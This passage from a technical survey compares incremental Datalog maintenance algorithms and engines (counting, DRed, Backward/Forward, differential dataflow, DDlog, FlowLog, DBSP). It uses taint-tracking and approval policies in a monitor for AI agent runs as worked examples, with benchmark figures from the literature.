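Labels on an event graph cannot get stuck in this way, because every edge runs from an earlier event to a later one. Suppose some Tainted labels survived an update without real support, and take the earliest event that has one. Its count is above zero, so either the event itself is untrusted or an edge reaches it from an earlier tainted event. Any such earlier event has a label with real support, because we chose the earliest event without it. Either way, the chosen event's label has real support too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works in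 reverse for Covered, which travels only backward from a security scan. If a policy's labels supported each other in both directions, they could get stuck.

Whether counting is safe for delegation depends on how the monitor represents it. When agent A hands a task to agent B and B hands part of it back, the event graph records each step as a separate event, so it has no cycle. But a table of standing permissions has a cycle if A may act for B and B may act for A. Reporting lines are normally trees, but nested user groups or a mistake in the staff directory can create a cycle there too.

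Counting can handle cycles if it keeps a separate count for each round of the evaluation in which a fact was derived. Ada's trust has one count for round 1, from her appointment, and another for round 3, from Ben, who became trusted in round 2. If the appointment is removed, the round 1 count drops to zero, so Ada no longer supports Ben in round 2, Ben no longer supports Ada in round 3, and all three counts reach zero. Motik and colleagues built such an algorithm on semi-naive evaluation, improving on an earlier one that used naive evaluation. Keeping a count for each round takes more memory than keeping a single count, and with recursive rules it can mean extra work even when facts are only added. For example, a new edge may let a label reach an event in an earlier round, and the evaluator then has to revise the counts further along even though the facts there haven't changed.

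### Delete first, then restore

Gupta and colleagues introduced a second algorithm in the same paper for recursive rules. Delete-and-rederive, or DRed, stores no counts. It deletes every fact that might have lost its support and then puts back those that still hold. The work falls into three phases:

1. Overdelete: remove every fact with at least one derivation that uses a withdrawn or already deleted fact.
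2. Rederive: for each deleted fact, check whether the remaining facts yield it in one step, and restore it if they do.
3. Insert: run semi-naive evaluation from the restored facts and any new input facts until nothing more follows.

Cycles cause no trouble. When Ada loses her appointment, the evaluator deletes Trusted(ada) and Trusted(ben). The remaining facts yield neither, so both stay deleted.

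Stephenson writes the first two phases as ordinary Datalog programs, which an existing evaluator can then run. For the taint rules, in which only the Untrusted facts can change, they would look like this:

```
Lost(x) :- WithdrawnUntrusted(x).
Lost(y) :- Edge(x, y), Lost(x).

Back(x) :- Lost(x), Untrusted(x).
Back(y) :- Lost(y), Edge(x, y), Tainted_left(x).
```

Tainted_left contains the labels that survived the overdeletion. Gupta and colleagues also use DRed when the rules themselves change, so an operator could amend a policy during a run without restarting the evaluation.

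Adding a second untrusted document, w3, to the seven-event run shows the difference from counting. The agent reads both w3 and v3 before it asks for the second file, so v4 depends on both. The monitor denies the email v6. A reviewer then relabels v3 as trusted, which withdraws Untrusted(v3).

| Derived fact | Count before | Count after | What DRed does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted(v3) | 1 | 0 | deletes it |
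| Tainted(w3) | 1 | 1 | leaves it alone |
| Tainted(v4) | 2 | 1 | deletes it, rederives it from w3 |
| Tainted(v5) | 1 | 1 | deletes it, restores it during insertion |
| Tainted(v6) | 1 | 1 | deletes it, restores it during insertion |
| Deny(v6) | 1 | 1 | deletes it, restores it during insertion |

With counting, the evaluator changes two counts. The count for Tainted(v3) drops to zero, so that fact is removed. The count for Tainted(v4) drops from two to one, so that fact stays and nothing further changes. With DRed, the evaluator deletes four Tainted labels and the denial. The rederivation phase restores only Tainted(v4), because Tainted(v5) and everything after it still lack a surviving predecessor. The insertion phase then restores the other three facts, leaving only Tainted(v3) deleted. The email correctly remains blocked because of w3.

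In the middle of this update, the materialisation contains no Deny(v6). A monitor that read the verdict then would release the email. It must wait until all three phases are complete, or read from a copy that the evaluator isn't changing. Placing Deny in a higher layer than Tainted also helps in this example. The evaluator then finishes all three phases for Tainted first, finds that Tainted(v3) is the only net loss, and never deletes Deny(v6).

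Five deletions take little work, but the number grows with the run. Suppose the dense run of 1,000 events opens with two untrusted documents, and a reviewer clears the first. With counting, the evaluator lowers 1,000 counts by one, and only one of them reaches zero. With DRed, it follows 499,500 edges and deletes all 1,000 labels. It then checks the same number of edges for surviving support, finds it only for the second document, and follows 498,501 edges to restore the other labels. Removing one label therefore takes about 1.5 million edge visits, three times as many as starting over. At ten million visits per second, the update takes 150 milliseconds with DRed and 0.1 milliseconds with counting.

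### Looking for another proof before deleting

The waste comes from deleting a fact before checking whether it has other support. *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation* (Motik, Nenov and colleagues, 2015) introduces the Backward/Forward algorithm (B/F), which checks for other support first. Before deleting a fact, the evaluator works backward to the rules and facts that could still derive it, then to whatever could derive those, and so on, listing each fact to check only once. It then works forward from the remaining input facts, and a listed fact is proved only if this pass reaches it. The evaluator deletes a fact and goes on to its consequences only if it finds no proof.

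After the reviewer clears v3, the evaluator finds no other source for Tainted(v3) and deletes it. It then checks Tainted(v4), finds the edge from w3, confirms that w3 is still untrusted, and stops without examining v5, v6 or the denial.

The list of checked facts keeps the search from looping. The evaluator starts from Trusted(ada) and reaches Trusted(ben), which leads back to Trusted(ada). That fact is already on the list, so the search stops. The forward pass has no appointment to start from, so it proves neither fact, and the evaluator deletes both.

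B/F works well when surviving proofs are short or plentiful, but when a fact has lost its support, the evaluator may have to examine every possible proof to establish that. Motik and colleagues expect DRed to do well when the deleted facts take part in few derivations. In their later article, they combine B/F and DRed in an algorithm with an adjustable balance between searching for proofs and overdeleting, and they conclude that no method is best on all inputs. In the worst case, counting and DRed go through every rule match in the old materialisation and every rule match in the new one, which limits how long an update can take. The combined algorithm may also revisit the old matches of recursive rules during its searches.

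### Adding counters to both methods

DRed and B/F both evaluate rules backward: they start from a conclusion and ask which facts could produce it. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2018), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, show that this can be inherently harder than evaluating the same rules forward. One of their examples has a natural reading for agents. A rule links two agents if they have read the same document:

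```
Shared(y, z) :- ReadBy(x, y), ReadBy(x, z).
```

Suppose the main agent has read 1,000 documents, and 1,000 sub-agents have each read a different one of them. Deriving the links takes a few thousand steps, since each document has only two readers. If the 1,000 facts about the sub-agents' reading are then withdrawn, DRed checks, for each deleted link between the main agent and a sub-agent, whether the two have another document in common. The rule is symmetric, so whichever of its conditions the evaluator tries first, 1,000 of these checks go through all 1,000 of the main agent's documents. That makes a million lookups, none of which finds a shared document.

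Hu and colleagues avoid most of these checks by adding counts to each method. Their version of DRed keeps two counts for each fact, one for derivations by nonrecursive rules and one for derivations by recursive rules. Nonrecursive rules use only facts from lower layers, which the evaluator has already finished, so a fact with a nonrecursive count above zero still holds, and the evaluator never deletes it. During overdeletion, a recursive count above zero doesn't guarantee that the fact holds, because the count may come from a cycle like Ada and Ben's. After overdeletion, any recursive derivation still counted uses only surviving facts, so the evaluator can restore a fact by checking its recursive count, without backward evaluation.

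Their worked example can be restated in terms of vouching. Administrators have appointed a, b and d. Both a and b vouch for c, c vouches for d, and d vouches for e. If a loses the appointment, plain DRed deletes trust in a, c, d and e, then restores it for the last three. With the two counts, the evaluator deletes trust only in a and c. It stops at d, who has an appointment, so it never reaches e. It then restores trust in c, whose recursive count is still one because b vouches for c.

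Hu and colleagues add only the nonrecursive count to B/F. They keep its backward search through recursive rules because that search lets the algorithm avoid overdeletion.

These counts would help less in the run with two vendor documents. Only the recursive rule derives Tainted(v4), so DRed with counts would still delete the labels of v3, v4, v5 and v6 before restoring three of them. For labels that move in one direction through an event graph, plain counting is correct and takes less computation. The hybrids are more useful for permissions, groups and delegation, where cycles can occur.

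### What the experiments found

Motik, Hu and their colleagues tested these algorithms on large datasets from the Semantic Web, a field in which people publish data together with rules for reasoning about it. UOBM is an artificial benchmark about universities, and Claros describes art and archaeological collections. In the 2015 experiments, Motik and colleagues deleted randomly chosen input facts and timed DRed, B/F and full re-evaluation. All times are in seconds.

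| Dataset and rules | Facts deleted | DRed | B/F | Starting over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM (a simpler university benchmark) | 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 102 |
| UOBM | 100 | 8,798 | 5.4 | 3,482 |
| Claros, with added hard rules | 7,500 | 7,419 | 19.5 | 4,855 |
| Claros, with added hard rules | 10,000 | 7,558 | 3,907 | 5,621 |

On UOBM, deleting 100 input facts should have removed only 160 facts from the materialisation. DRed overdeleted 1.8 billion and took almost two and a half hours, more than twice as long as recomputing the materialisation from scratch. The cause was a symmetric and transitive relation that links everyone from the same home town, so n people from one town give n² pairs and about n³ derivations. When a single link is withdrawn, DRed deletes every pair in the town, then rederives those that still hold.

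B/F usually found another proof quickly, but it could be slow when none existed. On Claros, its time jumped from under 20 seconds to more than an hour when the deletion grew from 7,500 facts to 10,000. The larger deletion removed one member from one of these tightly linked groups. To establish that the member no longer belonged, the evaluator had to rule out every possible proof through the others.

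Hu and colleagues later measured the versions with counts. The table shows the time in seconds to delete 1,000 input facts, averaged over ten random selections.

| Dataset and rules | Input facts (millions) | DRed | DRed with counts | B/F | B/F with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOBM, upper-bound rules | 254.8 | 1,186 | 179 | 32.0 | 1.2 |
| UOBM, recursive rules | 254.8 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
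| Reactome (biological pathways), upper-bound rules | 12.5 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Claros, with added hard rules | 18.8 | 1,742 | 1,144 | 653 | 561 |
| Paths from a single source | 3.0 | 1,685 | 10.5 | 253 | 247 |

The two UOBM rows have the same input facts and number of deletions, and differ only in how the ontology, the formal description of the subject, was translated into Datalog. The upper-bound translation derives everything the ontology implies and possibly more, while the recursive translation derives only correct conclusions but may miss some. DRed took about 2,000 times as long with the upper-bound rules as with the recursive ones, a far greater difference than switching algorithms made in either row.

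The dataset of paths is the closest to an event graph, since it is a random graph without cycles, with 100,000 nodes and a million edges. Its rules find the lengths of all paths from one starting node. Backward evaluation took the most time here, and DRed with counts, which doesn't use it, was by far the fastest. On every other dataset Hu and colleagues tried, B/F with counts was faster than DRed with counts. Keeping both counts made the initial materialisation at most about 7% slower.

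We can infer little about agents from the times themselves, because even the smallest of these datasets has six times as many input facts as a fully dense run of 1,000 events has edges, and a reviewer is more likely to withdraw one fact than 1,000. But the averages hide variation that would matter to a monitor, because an agent waiting for a verdict is delayed by the latest withdrawal, however short the average time is. On Claros, DRed with counts took a third of a second for one selection of 1,000 facts and 95 minutes for another.

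### Separate algorithms for difficult rules

Every method was still slow on tightly linked groups, because each goes through the derivations one match at a time. *Modular Materialisation of Datalog Programs* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2019) describes an engine that can use special algorithms for particular sets of rules, such as those that make a relation transitive. Each set forms a module with its own algorithm for additions, deletions and rederivations. The engine passes the module's changes on to the other rules and uses semi-naive evaluation wherever no special algorithm exists.

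For a relation that is only transitive, the module extends known pairs using links that the transitivity rule did not derive. On a chain, this reduces the work from order n³ to order n², the same saving as writing the linear rule by hand. For a relation that is also symmetric, the module finds the connected groups and lists the pairs within each. Hu and colleagues report that the modular approach often outperformed existing ones, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

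A monitor could encounter such a relation if its policy treated several accounts as the same person. With 100 linked accounts, the ordinary rules go through a million matches to produce 10,000 pairs. If the policy only checks whether two accounts belong together, the pairs are unnecessary too. The monitor can give each group an identifier, store one fact per account and compare identifiers. Withdrawing a link may split the group in two, so the monitor has to trace the group's remaining links again, but it visits each link only once.

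## Differential dataflow and the Datalog engines built on it

Differential dataflow uses one mechanism to add and withdraw facts, whereas Counting and DRed use a separate algorithm for withdrawals. It treats an added fact, a withdrawn fact and a new round of a recursive rule as changes to a collection at a certain time, and it keeps these changes instead of overwriting the collection. McSherry, Murray and colleagues introduced the model in *Differential dataflow* (2013) because existing systems for changing data could run loops efficiently only in special cases. They implemented it in Naiad, a data-processing system from Microsoft Research. The Datalog engines DDlog and FlowLog compile rules to a later version of differential dataflow.

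### Changes with two-part times

Each change is a triple of a record, a time and a signed count, such as:

```
(Tainted(v3), (3, 0), +1)
```

The count +1 adds one copy of the record, and −1 removes one. The first number in the time is the step of the run, which goes up whenever the monitor supplies new input facts. The second is the iteration of the loop that evaluates a recursive rule. Naiad's rules for these numbers, reproduced in *Paper Review Naiad* (Long, 2022), set the iteration to 0 when a record enters a loop, add one on each pass, and remove the number when the record leaves. Input facts and final results therefore have only a step.

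One time comes before another if neither of its numbers is larger and the two times differ. The time (3, 0) comes before (6, 2), but neither of (5, 2) and (6, 1) comes before the other, so the times are only partly ordered. To recover a collection A at time t, the engine adds up every change recorded at t or before:

A[t] = Σ δA[s], over all times s ≤ t

Rearranging the formula gives the change that the engine has to record at t:

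δA[t] = A[t] − Σ δA[s], over all times s < t

The partial order matters when the input changes after a loop has finished. An engine could run the loop again and record how each iteration differs from the one before, but this would take about as much work as the original loop. It could instead record how each iteration differs from the same iteration at the previous step. Differential dataflow uses both kinds of earlier result at once. *Composable Incremental and Iterative Data-Parallel Computation with Naiad* (McSherry, Isaacs and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example in which a loop runs on one input and then on a changed one.

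| | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, collection | A, B | A, B, C | A, B | A |
| Original input, changes | +A, +B | +C | −C | −B |
| Changed input, collection | A | A, C | A | A |
| Changed input, changes | −B | none | none | +B |

With the changed input, C still appears in iteration 1 and disappears in iteration 2. The engine records nothing new for C because the sum already includes the earlier +C and −C. It does record a +B in the last column, even though the collection is the same in iterations 2 and 3. Without it, the sum there would contain one +B and two −B, one from the original iteration 3 and one from the changed iteration 0, and the collection would hold minus one copy of B.

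### The email v6 as triples

In the seven-event run, each event arrives at the step matching its number, so v6 arrives at step 6. Iteration 0 of the taint loop contains the untrusted events, and each further iteration follows one more edge. When the engine joins two records, it multiplies their counts and assigns the result the later of their steps and the later of their iterations. Abadi, McSherry and Plotkin derive this rule for joins in *Foundations of Differential Dataflow* and prove that, if loops have a fixed number of iterations, a program run on changes gives the same result as the ordinary program.

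Before the email, the engine has recorded Tainted(v3) at (3, 0), Tainted(v4) at (4, 1) and Tainted(v5) at (5, 2). It computes HasSecret in a separate loop and has recorded HasSecret(v5) at (5, 0). The monitor then supplies Edge(v5, v6) and ExternalEmail(v6).

| New change | How the engine obtains it |
|---|---|
| (Edge(v5, v6), (6, 0), +1) | The new edge enters the loop |
| (Tainted(v6), (6, 3), +1) | The edge joins Tainted(v5) at (6, 2), and the result goes into the next iteration |
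| (HasSecret(v6), (6, 1), +1) | The edge joins HasSecret(v5) at (6, 0), and the result goes into the next iteration |
| (Deny(v6), 6, +1) | Outside the loops, ExternalEmail(v6) joins both labels |

This takes three matches, the same number that semi-naive evaluation needed for this step. The engine records no taint at (6, 0), (6, 1) or (6, 2), because the sum at (6, 2) already includes the labels of v3, v4 and v5. On a chain of 10,000 events that starts with an untrusted event, the last label appears at iteration 9,999, and the engine still derives it with only one match.

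Naiad can also skip iterations in which nothing changes. *Incremental, Iterative Data Processing with Timely Dataflow* (Murray, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical graph computation that takes 200 iterations on 100 computers. Deleting one edge might change only eight of those iterations, on two or three computers each. Naiad can then do work for only those 20 or so combinations of iteration and computer.

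### Withdrawing an input fact

Suppose a reviewer clears the vendor's document at step 7. The monitor supplies (Untrusted(v3), 7, −1), and the engine applies the same rules with a negative count:

```
(Tainted(v3), (7, 0), -1)
(Tainted(v4), (7, 1), -1)
(Tainted(v5), (7, 2), -1)
(Tainted(v6), (7, 3), -1)
(Deny(v6),    7,      -1)
```

The engine joins the withdrawn label of v3 with the stored edge to v4 and multiplies their weights, so the label of v4 gets −1 × +1 = −1. The same step repeats along the chain. Each −1 occurs in the same iteration as the +1 it cancels. HasSecret(v6) remains because the file is still sensitive.

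An event may have more than one source of taint, so the engine passes derived facts through the distinct operator, which outputs one copy of any record with a positive count. In the run with the second untrusted document, w3, Tainted(v4) keeps one of its two derivations. The output of distinct doesn't change, so the engine propagates nothing further, as in counting.

The iteration number lets the engine handle cycles. In the earlier example, Ada and Ben vouch for each other, but only Ada has an appointment. At step 1, the appointment supports Ada from iteration 0, Ada supports Ben from iteration 1, and Ben supports Ada from iteration 2. When the administrator withdraws the appointment at step 2, the engine adds up Ada's support at (2, 0). Ben's support for Ada, recorded at (1, 2), does not come before (2, 0), so the sum is zero and Ada loses the label. Ben loses it at (2, 1), and his support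 for Ada disappears at (2, 2). Counting handled the cycle in the same way, by keeping a separate count for each round.

The iteration numbers can also cause extra work. Suppose the user's request, v1, was untrusted too because it quoted a stranger's message. Every event from v1 onward is then tainted whether or not v3 is untrusted, and clearing v3 should change nothing. Plain counting lowers the count of Tainted(v3) from two to one and stops. Differential dataflow has to record that four labels now arise later:

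| Label | Iteration before | Iteration after | Changes at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted(v3) | 0 | 2 | −1 at (7, 0), +1 at (7, 2) |
| Tainted(v4) | 1 | 3 | −1 at (7, 1), +1 at (7, 3) |
| Tainted(v5) | 2 | 4 | −1 at (7, 2), +1 at (7, 4) |
| Tainted(v6) | 3 | 5 | −1 at (7, 3), +1 at (7, 5) |

The eight changes cancel out once they leave the loop. Processing them has no benefit when labels move only forward through an event graph, because plain counting is safe there. Dense graphs require little of this work, because a direct edge leads from the untrusted event to every later one and all the labels arise in iteration 1. In the dense run with two untrusted documents, clearing the first document therefore takes about as much work as it does with plain counting.

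### Knowing when a step is complete

In the example with v1, the engine removes Tainted(v6) in iteration 3 and restores it in iteration 5. Outside the loop, both changes belong to step 7. As with DRed, a monitor that read the denials between the two changes could release the email. The opposite can happen with negation, which the framework implements by subtraction. A request may add a denial that an approval then subtracts within the same step. Under a policy that allows whatever no rule denies, the monitor also needs confirmation that no denial is still pending.

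Naiad provides this information through timely dataflow, the layer beneath differential dataflow. A timely dataflow program is a graph of operators, such as joins and filters, that send each other timestamped messages. An operator handling a message may send others only with the same timestamp or a later one. For each place in the graph and each time, the system counts the outstanding messages. It lowers the count when it delivers a message and raises it for each message the operator sends in response. Once no outstanding message can lead to another at or before time t, the system notifies the operators waiting for t.

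Loops make it harder to tell when a batch has ended, because an operator's output can come back as its input. Streaming systems often send a marker along each connection to signal the end of a batch. As Murray and colleagues explain, an operator can pass on the marker only after receiving one on every input, but in a loop at least one input depends on the operator's own output. Naiad avoids this problem by tracking progress separately from the data. Each pass around a loop also raises the iteration number, so a message can never return to an operator with the timestamp it had when it left.

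A monitor can therefore supply all the facts for step 6, declare that no more will follow for that step, and read the verdict once the system reports the step complete. This completion report covers only the facts the monitor supplied. A late fact, such as a scanner's finding about an old document, belongs to a later step.

### Arrangements and compaction

The engine looks up join matches in an arrangement, an in-memory index of past changes. *FlowLog* compares an arrangement to a sorted dictionary that stores changes in batches and merges the batches over time. The engine needs an arrangement for each side of a join because either side may change. For example, it searches the labels when an edge is added and the edges when a label is withdrawn.

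Operators can share arrangements. The rules for Tainted and HasSecret both look up edges by their starting event, so one index of Edge can serve both. *Shared Arrangements* extends this sharing to concurrent queries and reports order-of-magnitude improvements in response time and resource use for interactive queries on rapidly changing data.

If the engine kept every change, its memory would grow even when the facts did not. Compaction prevents this by merging times when the difference between them can no longer affect any calculation. Once step 7 is complete, all future times have a step of at least 8. Any of them that comes after (4, 1) also comes after (7, 1), so the engine can move both to (8, 1) and add the counts. In the ordinary seven-event run, the +1 for Tainted(v4) from step 4 and the −1 from step 7 add to zero, so the engine discards the record. The engine can merge steps this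 way but must keep iterations separate, or Ada and Ben could again support each other.

Compaction works well for facts that are added and later retracted. FORGE's Current(id) changes at every check, but its old values all cancel. Compaction does not remove facts that still hold, such as the edges of a dense run. McSherry (2020), in *Managing memory with differential dataflow*, warns more generally that if a stream's data grow without bound, even clever compaction is unlikely to help.

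### DDlog: ordinary rules compiled to differential dataflow

Writing the operators and loops by hand takes many lines even for a short recursive rule. *Differential Datalog*, by Ryzhyk and Budiu, presents DDlog, a language from VMware Research whose compiler turns ordinary Datalog into an incremental program. The compiler translates the rules into a graph of operators, generates Rust code for it and links the code with the differential dataflow library. Recursive rules become loops. DDlog also supports stratified negation. Because the distinct operator can use a lot of computing resources, the compiler is designed to use it as little as possible. It is also designed to share indexes between operators.

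The surrounding program opens a DDlog transaction, inserts or deletes any number of input facts, and commits. DDlog applies all the updates together and returns the changes to the output relations. For step 6, a monitor would commit the edge into v6 and the fact ExternalEmail(v6), and receive Deny(v6) as an insertion. After the reviewer cleared v3, it would receive Deny(v6) as a deletion. The monitor doesn't have to handle iterations or progress signals itself. DDlog accepts only one open transaction at a time, so a monitor that puts several runs into one DDlog program has to queue their updates or combine them.

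The largest program Ryzhyk and Budiu had written in DDlog was a new version of OVN, a controller for virtual networks. It had about 6,000 lines, roughly as many as the C original, but unlike the original was fully incremental. They also rewrote a firewall manager whose core was a reachability query, which uses the same kind of recursion as the taint rule. The query took a few lines of DDlog, while the existing Java program had several thousand lines and had been heavily optimised by hand. The DDlog version was several times faster on artificial networks of 55,000 to 101,000 nodes. This supports generating update code from rules, at least when the alternative is a large program rather than two yes-or-no flags.

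DDlog is no longer under active development. Its repository is now in VMware's archive on GitHub, and Good First Issue's *vmware-archive/differential-datalog* dates the last code change to 7 July 2023 and lists 140 open issues. Development stopped well before the move, since Ecosyste.ms still listed the code under VMware's main account in March 2025, with the same last change and no archive mark. DDlog's developers have since turned to DBSP, a different approach to incremental computation. Anyone who builds a monitor on DDlog today would have to maintain the engine too. Differential dataflow, the framework underneath DDlog, remains active. Docs.rs' *differential-dataflow 0.23.0* (2026) records a build from 13 April 2026.

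### FlowLog: a separate plan for each rule

FlowLog uses the same framework but does more planning before generating the operators. It first turns each rule into a tree of joins, filters and projections (a projection keeps only some of the columns). The tree contains no loops and resembles an ordinary database query plan. A later stage adds the recursion, removes duplicates and connects the trees into one dataflow graph. FlowLog can therefore apply established database optimisations to recursive rules, one rule at a time.

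The plan decides the order in which the engine joins the conditions. DDlog follows the order in which the author wrote them. Take a rule that finds all events from which an even number of edges leads to a given target:

```
Reach(x) :- Edge(x, y), Edge(y, z), Reach(z).
```

Joining the two edges first involves three variables, x, y and z, so a graph of n events could produce up to n³ combinations. Joining Edge(y, z) with Reach(z) first leaves only the possible values of y, which the engine then joins with Edge(x, y), so no step involves more than two variables. FlowLog picks the plan whose worst step has the fewest variables. It does not rely on estimated table sizes, which are unreliable in recursive rules because the tables change in every round.

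Before the main joins, FlowLog also filters out rows that cannot match. On one rule from a medical ontology, the planner could not distinguish a good join order from a bad one. With the bad order, the program took 186 seconds and used 144 gigabytes. Filtering first reduced this to 86 seconds and 47 gigabytes.

*FlowLog* tests both techniques together by rewriting rules from three programs in 91 orders. With planning and filtering switched off, FlowLog ran out of time or memory on 25 of them. Soufflé, the engine that FORGE uses, timed out on 23. The full version of FlowLog finished all 91. This matters for agent policies because the people who write them may be security staff with no reason to know which join order is fast.

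FlowLog has two other optimisations that save memory. It merges adjacent operations to avoid storing the results between them, and it looks for identical parts of different rules so that it computes and stores each part only once.

### Boolean specialisation

Every triple carries a count, typically a 64-bit integer. If the input never changes, the count is often unnecessary, because a rule depends only on whether a fact is present. In that case FlowLog leaves out the count, and a stored record means that the fact holds. A join then requires both facts to be present, and a union requires at least one. Negation needs subtraction, so FlowLog converts presence to the number one, subtracts, and converts the result back.

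To handle withdrawals, an engine must track how many derivations of a fact remain, not just whether the fact is present. FlowLog therefore returns to integer counts in its incremental mode, so a monitor that updates its results at each step gains nothing from the presence-only specialisation. The specialisation would help with auditing a finished run, where the engine evaluates the rules once over a fixed record.

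### Initial evaluation compared with other engines

The 2025 *FlowLog* paper compares its engine with Soufflé, DDlog, RecStep (a Datalog engine built on a database), and the databases DuckDB and Umbra. The tests covered 41 combinations of program and dataset, including graph queries, program analysis and medical reasoning, and ran on a machine with 64 cores and 256 GB of memory. FlowLog was the fastest on 21 of the 41 with 4 threads and on 36 with 64 threads. The table shows a selection of the running times in seconds, with 4 threads before the slash and 64 threads after it.

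| Workload | FlowLog | Soufflé | DDlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, LiveJournal social network | 11.3 / 5.1 | 21.5 / 19.1 | 112.3 / 104.1 |
| Transitive closure, 10,000-node graph | 78.2 / 8.5 | 112.7 / 39.7 | 209.2 / 106.4 |
| Andersen pointer analysis, large input | 16.0 / 5.7 | 187.8 / 69.6 | 107.4 / 103.0 |
| Context-sensitive pointer analysis, httpd web server | 112.6 / 14.4 | 67.8 / 50.9 | 319.3 / 290.3 |
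| Disassembly of the cvc5 solver | 87.5 / 12.6 | 27.3 / 14.5 | 438.6 / 111.3 |
| Polonius, a memory-safety check for Rust | 215.4 / 41.4 | 202.4 / 337.9 | 583.1 / 526.4 |

FlowLog makes much better use of extra threads than the other two engines. With 4 threads, Soufflé was faster on three of the six workloads. An operator who monitors thousands of agent runs would probably give each run one thread, so the 4-thread figures are more relevant.

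The reachability query is essentially the taint rule with a single untrusted event. On the largest graph, from Twitter, DuckDB finished it in 62.9 seconds with 64 threads, compared with 94.8 for FlowLog. But FlowLog spent most of that time reading the input file, and the query itself took 17.5 seconds, compared with 44.8 in DuckDB. Loading speed matters less for a monitor, which receives its facts directly as events occur.

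A 2026 tool paper, also titled *FlowLog*, reports 24 further benchmarks with 32 threads, and FlowLog was the fastest on all of them. Some of the benchmarks come from DOOP, a program analysis that determines what the variables of a Java program can refer to, and the rest come from a simplified version of Polonius, another program analysis. Ascent, the third engine in the table, is a version of Datalog embedded in Rust.

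| Median speedup of FlowLog | DOOP | Polonius |
|---|---|---|
| Over Soufflé | 3.9 times | 5.9 times |
| Over DDlog | 22 times | 13 times |
| Over Ascent | 14 times | 3.3 times |

FlowLog and DDlog use the same framework, so the large gap between them comes from the planning and the other optimisations. All these times are for computing results from scratch, which a monitor does only when it starts, reloads a stored run or changes its policy.

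Changing the policy also means recompiling it. The 2025 paper reports that DDlog often takes more than 100 seconds to compile even small programs. The version of FlowLog in that paper interpreted its rules, but the 2026 version compiles them to Rust, as DDlog does, and its reported times exclude compilation.

### Memory and fixed costs

Differential dataflow has to keep enough of the past in memory to respond to any possible change. McSherry and colleagues acknowledged in the 2012 report that this state can often be as large as the collection itself. On four workloads in the 2025 tests, FlowLog used on average 3.5 times less memory than DDlog, but two to three times as much as Soufflé. In the 2026 tests, it used about twice as much as Soufflé on DOOP and 1.1 times as much on Polonius. These figures are for one-off evaluation. The incremental mode probably needs more because it has to store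 the counts.

A single agent run needs little memory. If event numbers, steps and iterations take four bytes each and a count takes eight, an edge with its time and count takes 24 bytes instead of eight. The 499,500 edges of a dense run of 1,000 events take up about 12 megabytes per index, compared with four megabytes for the bare pairs. A session of 100 events needs about 0.12 megabytes. A thousand of the larger runs at once would need 12 gigabytes for that index alone.

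The engine also does some work to confirm that nothing has changed. When a record changes, the engine may have to check the result at each combination of the new time and an earlier time at which related records changed. A fact that has changed often can therefore be slow to update until compaction has merged its history. Some operators may take quadratic time when the history is deep, according to an issue in the library's repository that Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TimelyDataflow/differential-dataflow issues and pull requests* listed as still open in 2025.

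Scheduling adds overhead that doesn't shrink with the update. Even for one new label, the system has to run each operator along the way, pass messages between them and update the progress counts. Murray and colleagues found that 64 computers with almost no other work to do took a median of 750 microseconds to agree that an iteration was complete. The match that derives Tainted(v6) takes a tenth of a microsecond at the assumed rate of ten million matches per second. A monitor on one computer avoids the network delay, which is probably most of the 750 microseconds, but it still has to schedule the operators.

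The fixed scheduling overhead of each iteration matters most when an update passes through many iterations. If a reviewer clears the only untrusted event at the start of a 10,000-event chain, the engine removes one label per iteration over 10,000 iterations. Extra threads cannot speed this up, because each removal depends on the previous one. In a dense graph with the same number of events, all the labels after the first disappear in a single iteration, so scheduling takes negligible time compared with following the edges.

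## Stream engines and how much of the run they keep

*DBSP* (Budiu and Ryzhyk, 2022) rebuilds the signed changes of differential dataflow from a few small operators. These operators come from digital signal processing, where a filter turns one sequence of numbers into another, and *DBSP* applies them to a sequence of databases. For a monitor, each database in the sequence is the set of facts that hold after one more step of the run. The operators also show how much an engine has to store, which matters because a run may go on for days. Stream reasoning researchers have worked out when an engine can discard old facts without changing a later answer, and several agent monitors from 2026 limit their rules so that they have less to store.

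### Signed sets and three operators

A signed set gives each fact an integer weight. An ordinary set has weight 1 for each of its facts and 0 for everything else, while a change may also contain negative weights. To add or subtract two signed sets, the engine adds or subtracts the weights fact by fact.

A stream s has one signed set, s[t], for each step t. Three operators turn one stream into another:

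- Delay shifts the stream by one step: z⁻¹(s)[t] = s[t−1], with the empty set at step 0.
- Differentiation subtracts the previous value from the current one: D(s) = s − z⁻¹(s).
- Integration adds up all the values so far: I(s)[t] = s[0] + s[1] + … + s[t].

In the seven-event run, the vendor's document v3 arrives at step 3 and a reviewer clears it at step 7. The stream of untrusted events then looks like this:

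| Step | Untrusted events | The same, delayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 3 | v3 | none | +v3 |
| 4 to 6 | v3 | v3 | none |
| 7 | none | v3 | −v3 |

Integrating the last column gives back the second, so integration and differentiation undo each other. The engine integrates a stream by keeping the current total and adding each change as it arrives, so it doesn't have to store the whole stream.

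### Making a query incremental

Suppose Q is a query that computes its result from the complete set of facts at one step. Its incremental version receives only the changes to the facts and returns only the changes to the result:

Q^Δ = D ∘ Q ∘ I

The operators apply from right to left, so the engine first integrates the changes into the full record, then runs Q on it, and then subtracts the previous result. An engine that followed these steps literally would re-evaluate Q in full each time and save no work.

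The savings come from the chain rule, (Q₁ ∘ Q₂)^Δ = Q₁^Δ ∘ Q₂^Δ. Budiu and Ryzhyk prove it by inserting an integration and a differentiation that cancel each other out between the two queries. An engine can therefore break a long query into single operations and make each one incremental separately. Many operations are linear, meaning that applying them to the sum of two signed sets gives the sum of their results. A linear operation is its own incremental version and needs no memory. For example, a filter that selects calls to an email tool only has to process the new event.

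A join does need memory. Let A and B be the stored facts on its two sides, and a and b the changes at the current step. Multiplying out, as for the delta rules with two recursive atoms, gives the change in the result:

(A + a) ⋈ (B + b) − A ⋈ B = a ⋈ b + A ⋈ b + a ⋈ B

The sign ⋈ stands for the join, which multiplies the weights of the facts it matches. Take a rule under which an approval is valid if a supervisor gave it:

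```
Valid(p, r) :- Approves(p, r), Supervisor(p).
```

In the table, A and a belong to Approves, and B and b to Supervisor.

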